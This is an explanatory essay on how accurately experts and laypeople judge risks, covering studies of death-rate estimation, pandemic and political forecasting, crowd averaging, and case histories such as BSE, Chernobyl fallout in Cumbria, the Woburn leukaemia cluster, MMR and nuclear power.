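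The students picked the deadlier cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both groups usually got it right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. They were much worse at estimating the ratio of deaths between the two causes, and the typical student was off by a factor of about 22. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only a fifth of the students thought strokes killed more, and on average the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

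In a further experiment, 74 people estimated yearly deaths from each cause. They tended to overestimate the rare causes and underestimate the common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease actually killed 15 times as many. They also put cancer well ahead of heart disease, which killed more people.

The researchers suspected that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). The news reports tornado deaths but seldom asthma deaths. To test whether people are simply bad at judging frequencies, the researchers repeated the paired test with English words, and the correlation between judged and true ratios rose from 0.69 to 0.90. People see a fair sample of English every day, which they don't get with deaths. Telling participants about their biases did not enable them to correct their judgments.

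In *Dead Reckoning*, Hakes and Viscusi (2003) told 493 adults in Phoenix, Arizona, that car accidents had killed 47,000 Americans in 1990, and asked how many had died from each of 23 causes. People tended to overestimate deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 1,500 Americans a year, and underestimate deaths from causes that killed more. That threshold has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 710 to 4,320, and would probably change if people were given a different number to start from. Lichtenstein and her colleagues had told some participants the number of car deaths and others the much smaller number of electrocutions, and the first group gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

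Education helped in the Phoenix survey, though not enough. Heart disease killed 720,000 Americans in 1993. The typical estimate was about 83,000 among college graduates and 28,000 among everyone else, so even the graduates were too low by a factor of almost nine. (These are geometric means, which a few enormous guesses distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

This pattern is weaker evidence of irrational fear than it may seem. Someone who doesn't know how many people die from botulism or diabetes will probably guess a middling number for both, which overestimates the rare cause and underestimates the common one even without any irrational fear. The mistakes about strokes and tornadoes are harder to explain this way, because people ranked the causes in the wrong order.

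### Underwriters and pilots

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, found that life-insurance underwriters were no better than students at directly estimating how likely people are to die of various causes. The underwriters did better on several other measures, but only by small margins.

Wright and colleagues described the results again in 2009 and reported that the underwriters were significantly better at judging how many times deadlier one condition was than another, but not at picking the deadlier of the two. Both groups underestimated these ratios. The underwriters were no better at directly estimating the chance that someone who gets a condition will die of it, although the chief underwriter said that this task captured the essence of his daily work.

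Helicopter pilots did better in a study with an unusually well-matched comparison group. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced Turkish pilots, who had flown an average of 2,412 hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men from the same military academy and aviation school, so sex, nationality and education could not explain a difference. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as power loss and lightning strikes, from 0 to 100.

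The pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the incidents' actual frequencies. The trainees' average correlation was −0.04, meaning their ratings were almost unrelated to how common the incidents were. The trainees gave lightning strikes an average rating of 69 and the pilots gave them 49, although none appeared in the accident records. One possible reason is that instructors discuss rare and common accidents about equally.

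A correlation of 0.29 is still low. The pilots seem to have considered how deadly an incident would be as well as how often it happens, so the test probably understates what they knew about frequency. The trainees were learning to fly, so they were not quite laypeople. Experience went with better estimates of danger, but in imaginary emergencies, participants with more flying hours were also more willing to take the dangerous option, such as overloading the helicopter to rescue four more people.

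### Forecasting a pandemic

Estimating how often people die from known causes is easier than predicting something new. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople for four predictions about the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts, recruited through social media, were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and a virologist. The table gives each group's median prediction, with a separate column for laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

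| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts were closer on all four questions, and differences in age and sex did not account for their lead. Laypeople greatly overestimated how deadly the virus was and greatly underestimated how many people would catch it. These errors partly cancelled out in their predictions of total deaths, where the experts' lead was smallest. Deaths were also the only outcome taken from a count. The other three relied on estimates by epidemiologists at Imperial College London, so experts who shared their assumptions may have had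 some advantage. But the gap between 4 million and 250,000 infections is too large for that advantage to explain much of it.

Both groups were overconfident. The researchers asked everyone for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the true answer, so a well-calibrated person's ranges should have contained it about three times out of four. The experts' ranges contained it 1.8 times out of four on average, and the laypeople's 0.5 times.

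Specialists in infectious disease were overconfident too. Recchia and his colleagues describe a survey from mid-March 2020 in which 18 American disease modellers predicted the number of reported US COVID-19 cases less than two weeks ahead. The upper end of their combined 80% range was 81,500, but 139,061 cases were reported. Their range for US deaths by the end of the year was 195,000 to 1.2 million, which included the official count of about 380,000. Published forecasts during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, by contrast, tended to be too high. Experts in this field often claim more precision than they have, but they do not seem to lean consistently towards alarm or reassurance.

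Some people without medical training also forecast the pandemic well. On several questions, practised forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus appear to have outperformed infectious disease modellers. But in early May 2020, the modellers' median forecast for US deaths that year was 256,000, which was closer to the actual toll than the Metaculus forecasters' median of 197,000.

### Politics and social change

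Political experts have a poorer record. Philip Tetlock, who later ran the tournaments that identified the superforecasters, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over nearly two decades, he asked them for probabilities on questions that usually had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average, they scored roughly as well as someone would by always giving each answer an equal chance.

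Tetlock's experts beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. But specialists were hardly better than experts from other fields who answered the same questions, and simple statistical rules beat both. How forecasters thought mattered more than their credentials. Those who drew on many ideas and readily admitted mistakes did better than those who explained everything with a single theory.

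Tetlock and his colleagues, in work cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that experts who appeared in the media and advised governments more often tended to be more overconfident. Journalists may prefer confident experts, or confident experts may seek attention. Either way, the public hears disproportionately from the most overconfident experts and may get a misleading impression of the profession.

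The most direct comparison between social scientists and laypeople came from a 2020 tournament, reported in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023). The organisers asked 86 teams to forecast up to 12 American trends for each month of the following year. The trends included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. The organisers gave the teams and 802 laypeople the same data, covering about the previous three years.

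Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the laypeople. The scientists did significantly better on four of the 12 trends, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. The organisers also made forecasts with three crude statistical methods, which extended the past average, random month-to-month changes or a straight line. The scientists beat all three methods on only one trend. In a second tournament six months later, with 120 teams and more data from the pandemic, they beat all three on five trends.

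Teams were more accurate if they had members who had published on the trend, or if they had experience of forecasting tournaments. Simple models were more accurate than complicated ones. In the first tournament, scientists did better than the laypeople if they used the past data in their models, but not if they relied only on theory or intuition. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

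The pandemic made social trends unusually hard to predict that year, so the test may understate how well social scientists can forecast in calmer times. But people most want expert advice in unusual times. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*, which reports on related research, the public expected psychologists and public health scientists to make the best predictions of the pandemic's effects on society.

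### When experience makes people accurate

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from different research backgrounds. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often excellent. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed. They concluded that an intuitive judgment deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is sound. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a broad consensus that expertise emerges only under conditions like these.

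The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tended to perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers tended to perform badly. He attributed the difference mainly to their tasks. The first group faces similar problems repeatedly and learns how its decisions turned out, whereas the second mostly has to predict human behaviour, which is less regular, and often gets little useful feedback.

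Wright and colleagues call this second requirement "learnability". A task is learnable if people have good data or models to work from and find out whether their judgments were right. To be accurate, experts also need questions that resemble their normal work and use familiar measures. In an earlier review, two of them counted six studies in which experts judged well and nine in which they judged badly, and found that these two requirements explained the difference. When a task isn't learnable, they expect experts to do about as badly as laypeople.

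This explains the underwriters' weak results, since they rarely learn whether a judgment was right. Feedback also has to cover the whole range of cases, and the news covers only some causes of death.

Rare accidents can't give pilots frequent feedback, but Thomson and her colleagues suggest that accident reports can substitute for it. When a Turkish military helicopter crashes, a committee investigates and sends a report on the causes to every unit, so pilots can learn from other pilots' accidents. This works partly because the chance of a hydraulic failure, for example, stays about the same for years. It would work less well for a technology that keeps changing, such as AI.

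Learnability is probably not the whole explanation, however. Few of the British experts had ever forecast a new pandemic, and none had received much feedback on such forecasts, yet they predicted infections and fatality rates far more accurately than the public. They knew how epidemics spread and where to find reliable data, and such knowledge can make an estimate much more accurate without repeated practice. But the experts seem to have lacked a good sense of how wrong they might be, which is the skill that feedback improves most.

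Incentives may also matter. Recchia and his colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts, who were too cautious rather than overconfident. The researchers suggested that the analysts were cautious partly because they felt pressure from having to answer for mistakes.

### How a crowd can beat an expert

Laypeople's combined judgment can be more accurate than an expert's even if nearly all of them are individually less accurate. In 1907 the British scientist Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a country fair and found that the middle guess was within 1% of the actual weight.

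The reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel out when people average their guesses. For any set of guesses,

crowd's squared error = average squared error − variance

The crowd's error is the distance between the average guess and the truth. The variance is the average squared distance between each guess and the average guess, so it measures how much the members disagree.

The proof splits each member's error into two parts, their guess minus the average guess and the average guess minus the truth. Squaring the sum of these parts gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products add up to zero across the group because the guesses above and below the average balance exactly. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error, and rearranging gives the formula.

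Suppose the true value is 10 and five people guess 2, 6, 10, 14 and 23. The last two columns show what happens if everyone guesses 10 higher.

| | Guess | Squared error | Guess plus 10 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 64 | 12 | 4 |
| Person B | 6 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| Person C | 10 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Person D | 14 | 16 | 24 | 196 |
| Person E | 23 | 169 | 33 | 529 |
| Average | 11 | 53 | 21 | 173 |

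The average of the original guesses is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The average member's is 53, and the variance of 52 makes up the difference. An expert who guesses 13 has a squared error of 9. That is better than four of the five members, but worse than the crowd. (Person C was exactly right, but nobody could have known in advance to listen to C.)

When everyone guesses 10 higher, they disagree as much as before, so the variance is still 52. But the average squared error rises to 173, and the crowd's squared error rises to 173 − 52 = 121, far worse than the expert's 9. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people, so an error everyone shares remains in full, however many people take part.

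The formula guarantees that a crowd does at least as well as its average member, but it doesn't guarantee that the crowd beats an expert. Experts can average their guesses too, so a fair test would compare a crowd of laypeople with a group of experts.

Shared errors are common. At least half of the British laypeople predicted 20,000 COVID-19 deaths or fewer, and at least half of the experts predicted 30,000 or fewer. The outcome was over 75,000, so asking more laypeople would not have helped, and averaging the experts' predictions would have done little. In the Oregon study, the students and the League members overestimated and underestimated nearly the same causes of death. After allowing for the general tendency to underestimate large ratios, the two groups' remaining errors had a correlation of 0.90.

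### Majority votes and independence

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is a similar result about votes. Suppose a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. If the group has three or more voters, and an odd number to avoid ties, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

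If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Around 40 such voters would match an expert who is right 90% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

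Independence means that one voter's being wrong does not change the chance that the others are wrong. Voting in secret does not ensure this. If 101 people copy their answer from the same newspaper, their majority is only as reliable as the newspaper. The same problem arises if they think for themselves but rely on the same evidence. If that evidence would mislead most people one time in five, the majority will be wrong about one time in five, no matter how many people vote.

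Based on the published percentages, a majority vote of the 111 Oregon students would have picked the deadlier cause in at least 85 of the 106 pairs, or 80%, compared with 71% for the average student and 84% for the best. If the students' answers had been independent, with a 71% chance of being right on every pair, the majority would almost never have been wrong. It was wrong on 19 pairs, including strokes versus accidents, because most of the students made the same mistake on those pairs.

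Discussion can spread good information, but it can also spread mistakes and make people's errors less independent. The Delphi method is meant to keep the benefit without the harm. People give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In a study that Wright and colleagues describe, the more accurate experts changed their estimates less between rounds than the less accurate ones. When that happens, the group's average can move towards the truth even though nobody knows in advance who is right.

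## When were lay people right about a technology, and when were experts?

Disputes over a whole technology are harder to score than forecasts of deaths or infections, because each dispute happens only once and can last for decades, and few of the people involved write down a probability. But later evidence has settled at least part of some disputes, so one can compare what experts and laypeople said with what happened. In the table, "official experts" are mainly the scientists and officials who advised or spoke for governments, and other scientists often disagreed with them.

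| Case | Official experts | Worried laypeople | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in Cumbria after Chernobyl, 1986 | Contamination will fall within three weeks | The advice ignores how hill farms work, and the local nuclear site is partly to blame | Restrictions lasted until 2012, and about half the caesium was not from Chernobyl |
| BSE ("mad cow disease") in Britain, 1986–96 | The risk to people is remote | Beef may not be safe | 178 people in the UK died of the human form |
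| Leukaemia in Woburn, Massachusetts, 1970s | Little response to complaints | Too many children are ill, and the water is the cause | The excess was real, and the water is a plausible cause |
| MMR vaccine, from 1998 | It does not cause autism | It may cause autism | Studies of over a million children found no link |
| GM food, from the 1990s | It is as safe as other food | It may harm people who eat it | No good evidence of harm |
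| Nuclear power, from the 1970s | Meltdowns will be very rare | An accident could kill tens of thousands | More meltdowns than predicted, but fewer deaths than many feared |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, from 2011 | German reactors are robust | They are too dangerous to keep | Pollution from replacement coal power probably killed many people |

### Sheep farmers and caesium

After the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the British uplands. Scientists and ministers at first called the effects negligible. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the agriculture ministry found on 13 May that lamb from the Cumbrian fells exceeded the legal limit for caesium by half. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. These restrictions and similar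 ones in Scotland affected about 9,000 farms and a fifth of the country's sheep.

The scientists were confident that a three-week ban would be enough, but the government extended it indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended 26 years later. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne traced the mistake to a model based on alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plants cannot take it up, and a lamb would eat only what had fallen on the grass. The fells have acid peat, where caesium stays available to roots, so it passed from soil to grass to sheep and back again. Scientists had studied caesium in peat before, but only to learn how deep it sank and how erosion moved it.

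The farmers Wynne interviewed knew things about sheep that the scientists did not. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with bentonite, a mineral that might lock up the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open fells would lose condition in a pen and ruin the results. The scientists ignored the warning, but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs on the cleaner valley grass, but one farmer said the grass would be "reduced to a desert in days".

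Watching the scientists at work also made the farmers doubt the official figures. One farmer said that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test one day, but only three failed when the inspector repeated it. MacKenzie found similar uncertainty among people who build and test missiles.

This evidence is about farming practice and measurement, and does not show that farmers could predict how long the caesium would last. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known it would persist and had warned the government, whose advisers were mostly physical scientists. They told him this after the event, but if their account is accurate, the government's main mistake was to consult the wrong experts.

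Many farmers also blamed Sellafield, a nuclear site close to the most contaminated land, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The scientists rejected this because of the caesium's mix of isotopes. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old fallout contains relatively little of it. Samples from Sellafield had about ten parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, and fresh Chernobyl fallout had about two to one. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. One farmer was roughly right in saying that Chernobyl had "gone on top of" earlier fallout, but those who thought that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong.

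In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans re-examined the case and drew a narrower lesson from it than many readers of Wynne had. They regard the farmers as uncertified experts whose knowledge of sheep and fells could have improved the science. On this view, which seems right, the case supports consulting people with relevant experience, but it gives no reason to think that the general public understood caesium better than the ministry did.

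### BSE and the cost of reassurance

Vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in Britain in 1986. A working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

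That month scientists reported a similar disease in a pet cat, and many schools stopped serving beef. A few outside scientists, such as the microbiologist Richard Lacey, called for much stronger measures, and a parliamentary committee ridiculed Lacey. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in ten young people. That disease eventually killed 178 people in the UK.

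A public inquiry into mad cow disease (BSE), led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in 2000. It found that the British government had not lied and had taken sensible precautions, such as banning the riskiest cattle organs from food, although it was sometimes slow to act and bad at enforcement. But officials were so worried about an overreaction that they ran a campaign to reassure the public, which the inquiry judged a mistake. The public felt betrayed when the link to human disease emerged.

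Southwood's group had reasoned largely by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any known harm to people. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, it would probably be harmless to people too. But nobody had shown that BSE was scrapie, and the inquiry later thought it probably was not. The agriculture ministry also had to both support the beef industry and protect people who ate beef, so its reassurances would have been hard to interpret even if its science had been better.

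The worried public was right that officials sounded too certain, but few people had any basis for estimating the size of the danger. Some of the alarmed scientists expected a much larger epidemic than the one that occurred. In 2000 a group of British epidemiologists still could not rule out as many as 136,000 cases.

### The Woburn cluster

In 1972 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in Anne Anderson's three-year-old son. She kept meeting other families in Woburn whose children had the disease, and suspected the town's reddish, foul-smelling water. The Harvard School of Public Health's *A mother's crusade for clean water* (2013) describes town leaders as dismissive, state health officials as unhelpful, and neighbours as afraid for the value of their houses. In 1979 the state closed two of the eight municipal wells after finding industrial solvents in them.

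A state investigation confirmed in 1981 that Woburn had more childhood leukaemia than expected. According to *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002), there were 21 cases by 1986, when 5.52 were expected over the 17-year period. If cases occur independently, a town picked in advance would have about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of at least that many. Chance is an unlikely explanation even allowing for the fact that people noticed Woburn because it was unusual, and that a cluster could have appeared in any of America's tens of thousands of towns and for any of many kinds of cancer.

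The cause is less certain. Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos, two Harvard statisticians, surveyed 3,257 households by telephone. They found that 15 children with leukaemia had received, on average, twice as much water from the contaminated wells as the average household. Anderson and other residents helped plan the study and make the calls, which could have biased the answers.

The 2002 study compared 19 of the sick children with 37 similar healthy ones. The odds of leukaemia were 8.33 times as high for children whose mothers might have drunk the contaminated water during pregnancy, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with no effect. Two findings support Anderson's suspicion. The risk rose significantly with the amount of exposure during pregnancy, and the number of new cases returned to normal after 1986, with none for eight consecutive years.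 But exposure after birth made no difference, and normal years would also have followed a chance cluster.

Woburn is also very unusual. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 official investigations that began because residents thought their community had too much cancer. Investigators confirmed 72 of the 567 suspected excesses (13%), linked three to a suspected exposure with varying certainty, and found a clear cause for one. Even the 13% overstates how often residents are right, because health departments may receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries each year and settle most of them without a formal investigation.

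Investigations could have missed real hazards in the other communities, because most clusters involve too few people for a reliable study and investigators often have no good measurements of past exposure. But someone who knew only that residents of an American town blamed a local factory for a cancer cluster should not have expected an investigation to confirm their suspicion.

### MMR and GM food

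In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children with bowel problems, most of whom had autism. Some parents and doctors recalled that the first signs had appeared within two weeks of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The researchers did not claim to have proved a connection, but Wakefield publicly recommended separate vaccines for each disease, and newspaper coverage spread alarm about MMR.

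A coincidence like this is common, because children usually get the vaccine early in their second year, when parents often first notice signs of autism. Suppose 5,000 vaccinated children first show signs during their second year, spread evenly over the 52 weeks. About 190 of them will do so in the two weeks after the injection by chance alone. Each family will have seen something real and frightening, but only a comparison with unvaccinated children can show whether the vaccine contributed.

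Danish researchers compared autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children in 2002, using records of 537,303 children, and again in 2019 with 657,461 others. Neither study found more autism among the vaccinated children. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010 after an inquiry found serious misconduct.

MMR vaccination in England fell from about 92% of young children in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and measles became endemic again by 2008. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) points out that a large mumps outbreak in those years had a different main cause: many young adults had been too old for the MMR programme when it began in 1988. This was not simply a case of laypeople against experts, since the alarm came from a doctor writing in a leading journal and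 most parents still had their children vaccinated.

In Pew's survey, scientists and the public disagreed most about GM food. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed about 900 publications on GM crops and found no substantiated evidence that food from them was less safe than other food. The committee considered feeding experiments, the health of farm animals before and after GM feed became common, and disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, and western Europe, where they had eaten very little.

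The committee acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of its 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose. Those conflicts are a good reason to check the conclusion against other evidence, but European agencies and researchers without such ties had reached much the same view. Critics of GM crops had a stronger case about farming than about food. The committee agreed that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem where farmers relied on herbicide-tolerant crops.

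### Reactor accidents

The American reactor safety study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In a core melt, nuclear fuel overheats and melts, but the radioactivity may stay inside the building. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so one core melt would have matched the estimate. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, melted five cores. Counts that include early and experimental reactors are higher.

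This evidence against the estimate is weaker than it looks. Fukushima's three meltdowns had the same cause, so it is better to count them as one accident. At the study's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The study also covered only American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Large American power reactors have had one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in about 4,500 reactor-years. The study's estimate implies about a 20% chance of at least one in that time.

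The experts probably understated the frequency, perhaps by a factor of three, but their clearer mistake was to sound too sure. An official review in 1978 concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors at once, much as one fire could destroy all three safety valves in a factory hall.

The public was less accurate about the death toll. Many laypeople in the 1979 ratings expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year, and some expected at least 100,000. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months. In 2005, United Nations agencies and the affected governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, and a 2006 study led by Elisabeth Cardis estimated about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Some estimates reach 60,000. Japan has attributed one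 death from the Fukushima accident to radiation and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath.

The reactor safety study estimated that its worst accident would also cause about 1,500 cancer deaths a year for some 30 years, or 45,000 in all. If people who feared 10,000 deaths were thinking of cancers too, they were not far from the experts' worst case. That worst case has not happened. At Fukushima, for instance, the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. So although the public was wrong about the accidents that have occurred, those accidents don't show how bad one might be.

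People can also blame public fear for too much. Hansen and Tickner found that reactor building in the United States began to decline years before the accident at Three Mile Island, although critics of precaution often say that panic after the accident ended it. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast.

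### Germany's phase-out

Public opinion had a clearer effect in Germany. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to end nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010. After Fukushima and large protests, Merkel reversed that decision, and Germany quickly closed eight of its 17 reactors. The federal Reactor Safety Commission found the plants fairly robust, but an ethics commission that included clergy, politicians and the sociologist Ulrich Beck recommended closing them all within a decade. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

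The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the consequences in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power plants to predict how much each would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, the deaths would exceed within four years the 4,000 projected for the people most exposed to Chernobyl.

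Nobody can identify these victims. The number comes from multiplying the extra pollution by a death rate from other studies, and it depends on what would otherwise have happened. If closing the reactors made Germany build wind and solar power faster, the true number was lower. The version published in 2022 put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths, a range that roughly reflects the uncertainty. The economists concluded that the benefits of the closures could outweigh the costs only if one greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

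Hammitt gives an example of how reasonable caution can lead to this result. One technology has a 99% chance of killing one person and a 1% chance of killing 1,000, so its expected toll is about 11 deaths. Another will certainly kill 101 people. Anyone who compares worst cases will choose the second, which kills about nine times as many people on average. If a government faces ten independent choices like this and always avoids the worst case, it will cause 1,010 deaths. If it always chose the uncertain technology, there would be about a 90% chance of only ten deaths.

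German voters may have had other reasons for wanting to close the reactors. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and some people object to leaving it to their descendants even if the expected deaths are few. If that was their reason, the estimate of deaths from coal measures the harm their choice did but doesn't show that they made a factual mistake. If they thought closing the reactors would save lives, they were probably wrong.

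### How common are false alarms?

A list of famous cases cannot show how often each side is right, because writers don't choose them at random. Sociologists have looked for conflicts in which local people proved wiser than scientists, and *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that such cases became "favored sites" for research. Critics of regulation collect scares that proved unfounded.

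The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of case histories. The first, from 2001, examined whether governments could have acted early enough to prevent harm from hazards such as asbestos. Its editors also asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. It therefore covered only real dangers that governments had neglected, which makes early warnings look more reliable than they are.

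Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume was meant to correct this. They looked for alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts, and found 88, mostly from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a government had taken regulatory action and there was later "high confidence" (at least 67% on the scale they used) that the suspected danger was absent. The table shows how they classified the cases.

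| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

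The review concluded that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued that an earlier version of the review labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of cause. A review using such criteria could miss false alarms even if there were many.

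Cox's objection has merit, and some of the classifications are odd. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food agencies generally consider it safe in normal amounts. They list BSE as uncertain, although it had killed more than 170 people in Britain by then. They also list GM crops as uncertain, and the National Academies' review would now count against the claim that GM food is dangerous. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

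The figure of four in 88 is therefore easy to misread. Of the 32 cases that were either real risks or genuine false alarms, four, or one in eight, were false alarms. If half of the uncertain cases proved harmless and governments had regulated them all, false alarms would rise from four to 20. The definition also leaves out the MMR scare, because the harm came from parents' decisions and no government restricted the vaccine. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since at least some of the items, such as acid rain and ozone damage, were plainly real dangers.

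Laypeople did not start most of the four genuine false alarms. One began in 1976, when a new swine flu virus infected 12 American soldiers and one died. Government advisers feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Two theories about flu cycles suggested that a major epidemic was due, and every new strain so far had caused one. Leading scientists unanimously supported President Ford's plan to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the virus returned, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The pandemic never came, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before reports of a rare nerve disease stopped the programme. By mid-December there had been 107 cases of the disease and six deaths.

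Scientists also warned about saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after it caused bladder cancer in rats. They learned only later that the mechanism does not seem to apply to people. The US agriculture department wrongly expected a maize disease to destroy a large part of the harvest for a second year, and encouraged farmers to plant more.

Public opinion mattered more in the fourth case, food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and pests. American regulators withdrew their approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The World Health Organization reviewed the evidence in 1981 and declared that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe. Regulators then began to approve it again. The experts had made the first mistake and corrected it, but many consumers still refused to buy irradiated food.

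### What favours each side

Laypeople do well when they can observe something that experts have not looked at. Anderson counted sick children before the health department did, and the farmers knew how their sheep behaved. This helps them more in noticing a problem than in explaining it. Anderson was right about the number of cases and may have been right about the cause, while parents who blamed the MMR vaccine saw real symptoms but got the cause wrong. A sensible official would therefore investigate such reports, even though most will lead nowhere.

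Distrust is useful when advisers have a stake in the answer, but it cannot replace evidence. If a ministry would call beef safe whether or not it was, people should ignore its reassurance, but they shouldn't conclude that beef is probably dangerous. British officials also had strong reasons to defend the MMR programme, and they were right. Large studies by researchers in other countries were better evidence of the vaccine's safety than any official's word.

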